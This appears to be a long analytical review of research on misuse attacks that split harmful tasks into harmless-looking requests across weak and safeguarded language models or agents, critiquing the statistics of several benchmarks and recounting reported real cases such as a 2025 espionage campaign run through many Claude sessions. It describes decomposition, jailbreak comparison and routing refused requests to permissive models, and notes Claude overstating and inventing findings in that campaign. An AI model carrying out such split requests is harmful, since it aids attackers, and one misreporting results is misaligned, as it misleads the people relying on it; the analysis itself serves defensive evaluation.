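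The last stage relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The model predicts what text should come next from everything in the prompt, so three well-made solutions make a fourth of the same kind more likely. Unlike training on a frontier model's answers, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the effect ends with the request.

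The adversary writes one set of instructions in advance and uses it every time, without needing insight into any particular task, such as how a given script works or what the frontier model would refuse. The weak model picks the related tasks. It can often do this even when it can't solve the original, because thinking of problems that resemble a hard one is usually easier than solving it. The instructions do draw on some human insight into the type of task. For the tweets, Jones and colleagues wrote separate instructions describing what sort of related task would be useful.

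### Hacking scripts

Claude 3 Opus wrote 130 hacking tasks that a single script could carry out. The weak models were Mistral 7B and Mixtral, and the frontier models were again the three versions of Claude 3. GPT-4 judged whether the scripts worked, and it may have made errors, as it may have with the vulnerable code.

| Model that writes the final script | Whole task in one request | Split task, same model | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
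|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 17.7% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8% | 10.8% | – | 9.2% | 13.1% |

Sonnet and Opus never scored above 1.5% when they had to write the final script, because they refused at least 96% of the time. The two Mistral models almost never refused, so they failed for lack of skill.

Mixtral's success rate doubled with help from Opus, but the counts are small, with 14 successes alone and 28 with help. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

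Mixtral attempted the same 130 tasks both times, so the results aren't independent. It would be better to count the tasks on which the outcome changed. Jones and colleagues don't report that count, but it must be between 14 and 42. It is 14 if Mixtral kept all 14 of its original successes and added 14 more, and a result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 8,000 times. It is 42 if Mixtral lost all 14 and solved 28 others, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The combination therefore probably helped, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

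Examples that Mixtral had written itself did not help. It succeeded on 11 tasks with them, three fewer than when it got the whole task in one request. Claude's solutions must therefore have contributed something that Mixtral's lacked, but the difference could have been general programming quality rather than anything specific to the related tasks. To find out, testers could give Mixtral three good Claude programs unrelated to the task. If those helped just as much, the weak model's choice of subtasks would hardly matter.

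The results for Mistral 7B are weaker, because its rise from 3 successes to at most 8 is within the margin of error. Yet it is the only weak model here that would pass alone with a 5% cut-off, since Mixtral fails. With Sonnet or Opus, Mistral 7B exceeds the cut-off by one or two scripts. The hacking experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a frontier model can make an unsafe model more effective, but poor evidence that two safe models become unsafe together.

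### A small model as the partner

Mixtral succeeded on 23 tasks when paired with Haiku, 21 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus. An adversary may therefore get much of the benefit from the smallest model in a family. Jones and colleagues also read the Opus result as evidence that the risk grows with the frontier model's ability, but the differences among the three partners are too small to show that, and Sonnet, the middle model, led to the fewest successes.

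Haiku also refused to write the final script much less often than the other two Claude models did. When it solved the related tasks itself, it succeeded on 14, up from 5 in a single request. The increase came because its refusal rate fell from 85% to 55%, while its success rate on the tasks it attempted stayed at about a quarter.

These tasks may be a poor test of newer models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which measured GPT-5's help to Llama and Qwen3, points out that strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues gave for their Python experiments. Somebody with access to such a model could ask it directly and would have no reason to split the task. A useful test of combinations needs tasks that current frontier models refuse and weak models can't do, and those tasks need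 replacing as both kinds of model change.

### Tweets for simulated users

In the other experiment, the adversary wanted three tweets that would make a particular person think worse of a particular US politician. Mistral 7B proposed harmless tasks that involved drawing conclusions from the person's past tweets, Claude 3 Opus did them, and Mistral 7B used the results to write the manipulative tweets. Jones and colleagues ran this on 100 combinations of one person and a politician, and on 100 combinations of two people and a politician, where each tweet had to work on both people. Opus scored 0% whenever it had to write the tweets itself.

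| Target | Mistral 7B, one request | Mistral 7B, split task | Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% |
| Two users | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% |

Jones and colleagues write that the benefit of combining models grew from a 5% improvement for one user to 33% for two. These are relative increases over the split-task baseline, equal to gains of 3.7 and 8.4 percentage points. For one user, splitting the task added about 21 points before Opus was involved. For two users, splitting and Opus each added about 8 points.

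They conclude that combining models matters more for harder tasks. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gain for one user is about the size of its standard error, and the gain for two users is a little over twice its standard error. The two gains differ by 4.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. As with the vulnerable code, the published margins may also be too narrow, because each group of three tweets shares a target and a politician.

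The larger problem is that no person read the tweets. Instead, GPT-4 predicted from each user's history whether the user would engage with a new tweet and feel worse about the politician. The histories came from accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, had run under false identities. Jones and colleagues used them because the data was freely available and raised fewer privacy concerns. But the people running those accounts were posing as other people, so the histories don't show what any real person believed.

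A prediction like this can't show whether somebody would notice or believe a tweet, how much their opinion would change, or whether the change would last until an election. GPT-4's judgments of what persuades people may also resemble those of other language models. If so, Opus may have helped Mistral 7B write tweets that fit those judgments without being any more persuasive to people.

Jones and colleagues call the experiment "entirely synthetic" but argue that, apart from the source of the histories, it matches what a real adversary might do. That is a fair defence of the attack method, but not of the outcome, which GPT-4 simulated. At most, the experiment suggests that a model that refuses to write manipulative messages can still help another model tailor them to a reader.

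### Manual and automated splitting compared

To split a task manually, the adversary has to understand that type of task well enough to find a harmless intermediate product, such as a secure program or an ordinary picture. After that, each task of that type takes only two requests. The method fails when there is no such product, or when the remaining harmful step is too hard for the weak model.

Automated splitting needs less understanding from the adversary, but the weak model has to propose useful tasks, learn from the solutions and fit them all in its prompt. It also takes more computation and time. The tweet histories often made the prompts tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and testing a single frontier model took days because of the provider's rate limits. The method can fail early if the weak model proposes tasks that are irrelevant, or so close to the original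 that the frontier model refuses them. Jones and colleagues measured refusals only at the final stage, so their results don't show how often Claude refused a proposed task.

The largest gain from automated splitting was 10.8 points, for Mixtral on hacking scripts, compared with 39 points from manual splitting, for Llama 2 70B on vulnerable code. Mistral 7B, which was in both experiments, gained about 4 points on hacking scripts and 25 on vulnerable code. Mixtral was an exception, gaining more with automated splitting than the 6 points it gained with manual splitting. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and the hacking experiment left out Llama 2 70B.

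The most likely reason for the difference is how much work the weak model has left to do. In a manual split, the frontier model does the hard part of the task and the weak model only modifies the result. In an automated split, the weak model still has to write the whole harmful script, with only related examples to guide it. A model that can't do a task may also be a poor judge of which examples would help. One-user tweets had less room for improvement, because Mistral 7B already succeeded 68% of the time without Opus.

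Jones and colleagues used manual splitting where they could see a natural split, which favoured that method, and automated splitting for tasks that are hard to divide by hand. Their results therefore don't show that people split tasks better than models do. Showing that would require testing both methods on the same tasks, with the same models.

### Better splitters and better answers

Jones and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. They expect an adversary to do better with an agent that keeps adjusting its questions to the frontier model's answers, or with a weak model trained to get as much as possible out of a particular frontier model. They tested neither, but the conjecture is sensible because in their own method they ask for three tasks and never revise them.

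Later research supports part of it. Brown and colleagues increased the number of subtasks and trained the splitting model on harmless examples. Together, these changes raised success on harmful biology questions for six of the seven target models. On cybersecurity questions, which are closer to the hacking scripts, they found only modest gains from splitting.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the model that answers the questions. One open-weight model, with 14 billion parameters and its refusals removed, split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and later combined the answers. Four language models then compared the results in pairs and chose the one that gave more practical help. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger answering models could produce more useful results. This is better evidence for the effect of a stronger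 partner than the three Claude models provide, because it covers 600 goals instead of 130 tasks and two model families instead of one. But the comparisons only rank the answering models, and don't show how much any of them added to what the 14-billion-parameter model could do alone.

A fairly small model can write questions that a well-safeguarded model mostly answers, which helps with the question that the hacking experiment left open. Across all the answering models, about 90% of the answers contained no refusal. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 79% contained no refusal, 19% were partial refusals and 2% were complete refusals. Automatic splitting is now also used to build safety tests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to divide harmful tasks into six subtasks on average.

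Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect more risk from better answering models. Let R be the probability that the combined answers produce a forbidden result, and let R* be the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. With k questions, they prove that

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

where Δ measures how far the real model's answers are, on average, from the ideal model's. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and R has to move closer to R*. If the training data already contains the scattered pieces of a harmful plan, R* may be high.

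The bound is too loose to be much use for long answers. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with five questions the bound is informative only when Δ is below 0.4. Δ adds up over the whole answer, so an average gap of only 0.01 per token over 500 tokens gives a Δ of 5 and a bound of about 3.5. Liao and colleagues don't claim that risk must rise with scale, and their experiment supports that idea more strongly than their theorem does.

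*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports no clear pattern of larger or newer models helping more, and even the most helpful models rarely provided more than a basic internet search would. Weak safeguards made more difference than size or release date. When the testers split tasks into harmless-looking requests, a small Llama model without safeguards scored higher than most of the safeguarded models.

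The adaptive agent remains the least tested part of the forecast. In the studies by Brown et al. and Liao et al., the splitting model wrote all its questions before it saw any answers, so it could not follow up on a useful answer or replace a question the other model had refused.

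## Measuring what the safeguarded model adds

Liao and colleagues could rank the models that answered the split-up questions, but a ranking doesn't show how much any of them added to what the adversary could already do. The usual safeguard tests don't show this either, because they measure how often a model refuses or how often an attack forces it to produce something plainly harmful. In a combined attack, the frontier model gives harmless answers to harmless requests, so both measures look good however much the adversary has gained.

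*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) calls somebody who works this way an inferential adversary. An inferential adversary wants information and doesn't mind if every answer along the way is innocent, whereas a person using a jailbreak wants the model to write a forbidden text. In one of the paper's examples, a fraudster wants to cheat elderly people. A model that refuses to explain how may still describe common scams, because many people ask about scams to avoid them.

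Counting harmful outputs can also overstate the risk, because the count includes answers that barely help the adversary. Jailbroken models often give vague or wrong instructions, and a harmful-looking answer adds little if the adversary could have found it with a web search. To measure what the model contributes, a tester has to compare what the adversary can do before and after getting its answers.

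### Impermissible information leakage

Glukhov and colleagues make this comparison with probabilities. Their adversary is a small language model facing a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can read off how much probability it gives to the correct option. Let p_before be that probability before the small model consults the safeguarded one, and p_after the probability afterwards. Impermissible information leakage is then

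leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures the factor by which the adversary's belief in the correct answer has grown. On its own, it would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold, although only the first adversary now knows the answer. Multiplying by p_after corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

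On one biology question, for example, Mistral 7B at first assigned a probability of 10% to the correct answer and 84% to a wrong one. After it sent three sub-questions to a larger model, it assigned 98.5% to the correct answer, a leakage of about 2.25.

The score depends heavily on how wrong the adversary started out. A rise from 0.25 to 0.9 scores 1.15, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.9 scores 6.12, so a few questions on which the small model was confidently wrong can dominate an average. Glukhov and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding questions on which the small model was nearly certain of one option at the start.

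A bigger problem is that the measure subtracts little when the larger model's answers mislead the adversary. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores only −0.22. Suppose the answers move one question from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 0.9 to 0.1. The adversary is no better off overall, yet the average leakage is 0.88. The paper also reports the share of initially wrong answers that became right, but that figure ignores right answers that became wrong. Positive average leakage therefore doesn't prove that the adversary gained anything. It is more useful for comparing two attacks, if they mislead the adversary about equally often.

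### Splitting compared with a jailbreak

The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the preprint of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) kept the biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, and placed the same filter around the larger model. Two small models then tried to get the answers, once by splitting the questions and once with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a model keeps revising its own prompts.

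| Small model | Subject | Leakage from splitting | Leakage from PAIR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

The margins are standard errors. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral on chemistry was not significant. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still occur about a third of the time. Mistral's biology result is also less certain than it looks, because only the two Llama results have p-values below 0.0125, the threshold under a strict correction for running four tests.

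The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 is larger, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, three small models and four larger ones. On average, splitting leaked more in this version too. It still worked against a version of Llama trained to forget hazardous knowledge, whose own score on WMDP had fallen from 66% to 37.5%.

Brown and colleagues object that WMDP is a poor test of misuse because frontier models don't refuse its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them, so an adversary could ask the model directly. This objection is only partly fair to Glukhov and colleagues, who had selected questions that their filters would block. Their experiment shows that information can get around a filter, but it is much weaker evidence about what an adversary gains from a frontier model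 that would have answered anyway.

### Fifty questions

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown and colleagues) uses misuse uplift, the simpler measure already applied to Llama and Qwen3. Misuse uplift is the success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate on its own.

An uplift of 0.2 means 20 more correct answers per hundred questions, after subtracting any that the weak model first got right and then got wrong. This measure is simple, but it misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. If the probability the weak model assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.55 to 0.95, it picks the same option as before and the uplift is zero.

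As with the hacking scripts, a useful test needs tasks that weak models can't do and safeguarded models refuse. A strong model without restrictions must also be able to do them, or it would have nothing to add. Existing test sets don't meet all three conditions. The small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B completes more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. On WMDP, frontier models answer the questions instead of refusing.

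Brown and colleagues therefore built their own set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which they also use to test ways of detecting misuse. Each question had to get through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites a WMDP question to make it harder and more dangerous.
2. Several strong models without refusals answer it, and it stays only if they all agree.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives it, and it stays only if Claude refuses.
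4. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, attempt it, and it stays only if at least four of five runs give a wrong answer.

This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the 4,800 candidates reported in the main text, although the three rounds described in an appendix add up to 7,500. The same method produced 15 cybersecurity questions. Hard mathematics questions and standard jailbreak requests yielded none, which suggests that few tasks are both difficult and reliably refused.

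To check the difficulty of the new questions, Brown and colleagues compared ten models. Scores closely followed general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, versus 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. The correlation for the new questions is high partly because the filters keep questions that strong models agree on and weak models get wrong.

### What the strong models added

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was the weak model, and each attack could call the safeguarded model twelve times per question. The table compares the best of four jailbreak methods with splitting, first in its original form and then with more sub-questions and a specially trained splitting model.

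| Safeguarded model | Best jailbreak | Original splitting | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 scored only 1.3% when asked directly and little more when jailbroken, but about 50% with splitting. This fits the earlier argument that combinations matter most where safeguards are strong. Splitting beat the best jailbreak on only three of the seven models, however, so Brown and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it outperforms the best jailbreaks. A jailbreak did better on the other four, including by 1.7 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding a jailbreak to splitting can also help, raising success from 84% to 87%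 on an easier set of 126 questions.

With 50 questions, each is worth 2 points, so the 1.7-point difference on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less than one question. Repeating the attacks reduces the effect of luck within each question, but not the uncertainty from using so few questions. For a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 7 points. The 32-point gap between splitting and jailbreaking on GPT-5 is far too large for that to explain, though part of it comes from how the benchmark scores refusals.

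### When splitting lowers the score

Brown and colleagues tested whether the weak model gains from the strong model's answers or only from working through a question in smaller steps. They used Mixtral 8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. The score rose with the number of sub-questions when GPT-4.1 answered them, but not when Mixtral answered them itself (a single-model decomposition baseline). This suggests that the gain came from GPT-4.1's answers.

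They then repeated the comparison on WMDP's biology questions, which GPT-4.1 will answer directly. On these questions, splitting consistently scored lower than asking directly. If small steps were generally a better way to solve biology questions, splitting should have helped here too.

The failures that Glukhov and colleagues describe suggest why splitting does worse. On some questions about a computer program, the small model's sub-questions left out the program, and the larger model responded that it could see no code. Other sub-questions repeated the original question, which gains nothing over asking it directly. Splitting can therefore lose information, and an adversary has a reason to do it only when the larger model refuses the direct request.

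The experiment would be cleaner with a different pair of models. GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate questions and may know their subject matter unusually well, and Mixtral was one of the models whose failures were used to select the final questions. Neither fact explains why Mixtral's own sub-answers didn't help it, but both could make GPT-4.1's help look larger than it is.

### Refusing and guessing

GPT-5's 1.3% score on direct requests is a misleading baseline. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 scores lower because the benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers. An adversary who gets a refusal can still guess, and if all of GPT-5's failures were refusals, guessing on those questions would raise the score to 26%.

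The same correction affects the comparison with jailbreaks. The best jailbreak on GPT-5 scored 18.7%, also worse than guessing. If every failure was a refusal and the adversary guessed each time, the jailbreak would score about 39%. Splitting needs no correction because the weak model always picks an option at the end, whether or not GPT-5 helped. The advantage of splitting over jailbreaking GPT-5 could therefore be as small as 12 points instead of 32. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would show where in that range it lies.

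The best available baseline for measuring uplift is the weak model working alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions, answered the parts and combined the answers itself. With GPT-5's help, it scored between 45% and 51%, an uplift of 12 to 23 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 10 points, so the lower end of that range could be due to chance. Both attacks used the same questions, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. GPT-5 most likely helped, but it added much less than the full jump from 1.3% to 50.6%.

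Selecting questions that weak models fail can also inflate the measured uplift. A model that gets a question right half the time will still fail at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, so some questions it can often answer will pass the filter. When the model is run on them again, its score goes up without any help. A tester who used the filtering runs as the baseline would mistake this increase for uplift. The 28% to 33% comes from separate runs, which avoids this error.

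Even with a fair baseline, the uplift applies only to the kind of question that passes the filters. The filters remove any question that weak models can already answer, that safeguarded models will answer, or that strong models disagree about. This selection makes sense for testing whether uplift can occur at all, but a 20-point uplift on the remaining questions doesn't measure how much GPT-5 adds to biological misuse in general.

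The result also depends on the choice of weak model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 51% with GPT-5's help, but the much larger Qwen3 235B scored 73% without any. An adversary with the hardware to run Qwen3 would do better to use it alone than to combine the smaller model with GPT-5. GPT-5 did not raise Qwen3's score, but Gemini 2.5 raised it by 12 points. Gemini 2.5 also helped the other three large open-weight models in the comparison more than GPT-5 did. An uplift figure for a frontier model means little unless the tester also names the weak model and reports what that model scored on its own.

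### From a correct answer to harm

None of the four filtering steps involves a biologist. The benchmark treats an answer as correct because several strong models agree on it, but models can share a mistake. A shared mistake enters the answer key, and a strong model that passes it on to the weak model gets credit for helping. Some of the measured uplift could therefore come from false information, which might even hinder an adversary.

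The multiple-choice format makes the adversary's job easier because the splitting model can ask about each of the four options, whereas someone planning an attack doesn't start with a short list that contains the right answer. In other respects, the experiment may underestimate the adversary. Brown and colleagues define uplift as what a model adds to an attacker's own knowledge and tools, and they assume an attacker with moderate expertise. But the experiment uses the weak model in place of the attacker's knowledge, and no person takes part who could notice a bad answer or ask a better question. The uplift trials that developers run with human participants come closer to real misuse, but they are much slower and harder to repeat for every pair of models.

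Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argue in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* that existing safeguard evaluations are often hard to connect to real-world decisions. They propose that a developer estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and feed that estimate into a quantitative "uplift model". For an attack that combines models, the estimate would have to include the effort of splitting the task between them, which may be small, since no safeguard has to fail.

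A simple calculation shows how much depends on this last step from score to harm. Suppose a project requires ten independent correct answers and the adversary gets one attempt at each. The chance of getting all ten is about 6 in a million at 30% per question and about 1 in a thousand at 50%, which is more than 160 times as high but still small. If the adversary can check answers and try again, both chances rise and the ratio between them shrinks. If the main obstacle is obtaining materials or handling them safely, the extra 20 percentage points may make no difference.

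## Agents, split tasks and cases of real misuse

Estimating real harm from a multiple-choice score requires several guesses. Tests of agents require fewer, because an agent uses tools to change files, databases and accounts, and a tester can check for damage afterwards.

### Results that outlast the conversation

In the attacks on chat models, the adversary had to carry each result to the next model in a prompt. Agents leave their results where they work. Suppose somebody organising a conference has one agent save the guest list in a shared folder. The next day, they have another company's agent print a badge for every name on the list. The second agent has no access to the first conversation, but it can read the list in the folder. Somebody with a harmful aim can work the same way, making a series of changes that each look like ordinary office work.

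The threat model of Jones and colleagues needs only a small change to cover this. Besides the prompt x, an agent reads and alters the state of its surroundings, s, so request number i gives

sᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

and the adversary succeeds after n requests if the final state passes the test, r(sₙ) = 1. The models m₁ to mₙ can be different or all the same. None of them has to see the whole plan. The adversary may not need a weak model to put the pieces together either, because they are already in place when the last request ends.

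### DecompBench

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, first published in June 2026 and later revised, Vikhyath Kothamasu, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav test agents under these conditions. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, harassment and unauthorised access. Two other categories, tampering with records and financial crime, make up nearly half of the tasks.

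The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a chart of the steps towards a harmful goal. They filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. GPT-4o turned each completed chart into a written task, and the researchers checked every task themselves.

Each agent attempted every harmful task both whole, in a single request, and split into subtasks, which it received one at a time. GPT-4o had divided each task in advance into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The testers cleared the conversation before each subtask, to imitate an adversary who opens a new account every time, but left the workplace as the agent had left it. Three safety classifiers, given the subtasks without their context, rated about 97% of them harmless.

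A task has about four checks on average, such as whether a particular row has appeared in the database, and counts as completed only if the agent passes them all. Three-quarters of the checks use fixed rules, and GPT-4o judges the rest. On a sample of 150, GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time. These scores are therefore more trustworthy than those from the vulnerable-code experiment, where GPT-4 judged everything.

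The seven agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Qwen3-Coder behaved differently from the other six.

| Outcome | Six agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3–96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused at least one subtask of the split task | 5.5–16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed the whole task | at most 2.8% | 15.7% |
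| Completed the split task | 42.7–68.3% | 32.0% |

Splitting the tasks raised each of the six agents' completion rates by about 40 points or more. The testers ran the larger models only once, but with 253 tasks the standard error is about 3 points, so luck can't explain a rise that large. Refusals of individual subtasks were rarer than the table suggests, because declining any one subtask counts as refusing the whole task. If refusals are independent, the agents declined about 1% to 3% of subtasks.

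When an agent failed to complete a split task, it was usually because it made a mistake operating the workplace software. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. The strongest models weren't the most useful to the adversary. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the logs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking.

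They also found no consistent link between the number of subtasks and success. This is surprising, since a chain of nine steps can fail at more points than a chain of three. Perhaps the steps in a longer chain are easier.

### One agent for every subtask

DecompBench shows that split requests get past refusals. It does not show whether an adversary gets further by sending them to different models, because one agent did every subtask. The whole tasks serve as a single-shot baseline and the split tasks as a single-model decomposition baseline, but there is no attack combining models to compare them with. GPT-4o divided the tasks, so a second model was involved, but the testers used the same splits for every agent and so could not measure the effect of a better or worse splitter.

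No agent completed a task after refusing part of it, so an adversary who sent refused subtasks to a more compliant model could have completed at most another 16.6% of the tasks. The gain would have been smaller if the agents had also made mistakes elsewhere in those tasks. Giving each subtask to the model that is best at it might have helped more, since most failures came from mistakes rather than refusals.

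Splitting worked much better on the workplace tasks than on the vulnerable code, where one half of the split task was still openly harmful. When GPT-4o split the workplace tasks, the parts contained very little that an agent would refuse, and a single safeguarded model could usually complete all of them.

To check that the tasks were too hard for a weak model, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them whole to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed. The model never refused, but it completed none of the tasks and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks. But they never tested it on the split tasks. If it had completed a third of those, the safeguarded models' contribution would have been much smaller than it appears in the table.

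An 8-billion-parameter model is also a weak baseline. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder, which completed about 40 of the whole tasks and 81 of the split ones. GLM-5.3, one of the six agents that did well on split tasks, is also open-weight. Someone who removed its refusal training might not need to split tasks. To estimate what GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 adds for an adversary, a tester would have to subtract what an unrestricted GLM-5.3 can do on the same tasks, which the experiment did not test.

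The completion rates also don't apply to harmful tasks in general, because the researchers designed these tasks to split into harmless pieces. They compared three of their agents with results on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns. After splitting, refusal rates were 7.4% to 24.4% on MT-AgentRisk, compared with 1.8% to 6.2% on DecompBench. Many real tasks may be as hard to split into harmless pieces as those in MT-AgentRisk, or harder.

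A simulated workplace leaves out other obstacles. The agent's tools are already connected to the company's systems, as an employee's would be, whereas an outsider would have to break in first. Real companies also have auditors, and colleagues who may ask why an invoice has changed. Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture how attackers behave or what constrains them.

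### The 2025 espionage campaign

People were splitting up attacks for AI agents before DecompBench existed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

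The group had built software that ran many Claude sessions at once. Claude divided each attack into technical tasks and carried them out in separate sessions, where each task looked legitimate by itself. The software tracked progress, collected the results and used them to generate the next requests. Claude also kept notes, so work could resume days later. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps.

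This went further than DecompBench, where GPT-4o sets all the subtasks before the agent starts. The group's software adapted each request to the results of earlier ones, much as Jones and colleagues had predicted adversaries would. They expected a weak model without safeguards to write the requests, but in this case Claude did the splitting too.

The safeguards failed partly because the operators split the work into separate requests, but the operators also deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the two, so we can't tell from its account how much the group would have achieved by splitting requests alone.

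Claude's mistakes held the campaign back. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, and the threat model of Jones and colleagues does not count the effort of such checking.

The campaign is good evidence that attackers split work between sessions on a large scale. It gives no evidence about whether they also combine models, because Anthropic reports only on the use of Claude, which it acknowledges is all it can see.

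### Other split work with one company's models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these operations because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common any kind of misuse is.

Somebody in Iran used Claude to develop software for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user had broken the work into small web-development jobs. This contrast is similar to the one in DecompBench, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the small jobs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

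In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several Claude sessions with different roles, such as writing code and reviewing it, and divided the work so that no single session revealed the purpose. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours for help working out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use.

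A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations relied on target lists, progress records and standing instructions saved between sessions, which let each new session continue where the last had stopped. DecompBench imitates this persistence, except that the group kept its records on purpose.

Organisation of this kind may now matter more than expertise. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration rather than technical skill now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. The sample includes only people who were caught, so the most careful ones are probably missing.

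People can make harmless-looking requests without having split a task to get past safeguards. Brown and colleagues discuss two earlier cases involving OpenAI's models. Before a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In the other case, people with false identities used language models to write cover letters and interview answers while applying for remote jobs. Brown and colleagues describe the second case as decomposition that avoided refusals. That probably reads too much into it, since every job applicant needs a cover letter and interview answers, and these are already separate tasks.

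### Three cases with models from several developers

The September 2026 report also describes people who used Claude together with other developers' models. Their reasons differed, and in each case Anthropic is the source for what all the models did.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, involved altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

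Claude wrote much of the code for this arrangement and gave editorial help with the research documents. The other models were meant to take the requests Claude refused. Nobody had to split a task, as the adversaries in the experiments did, because each request could be sent whole to a model that would accept it. The developer evidently thought the combination was worth building and testing. But Anthropic doesn't report what the other models answered or whether the answers helped the research, and it doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

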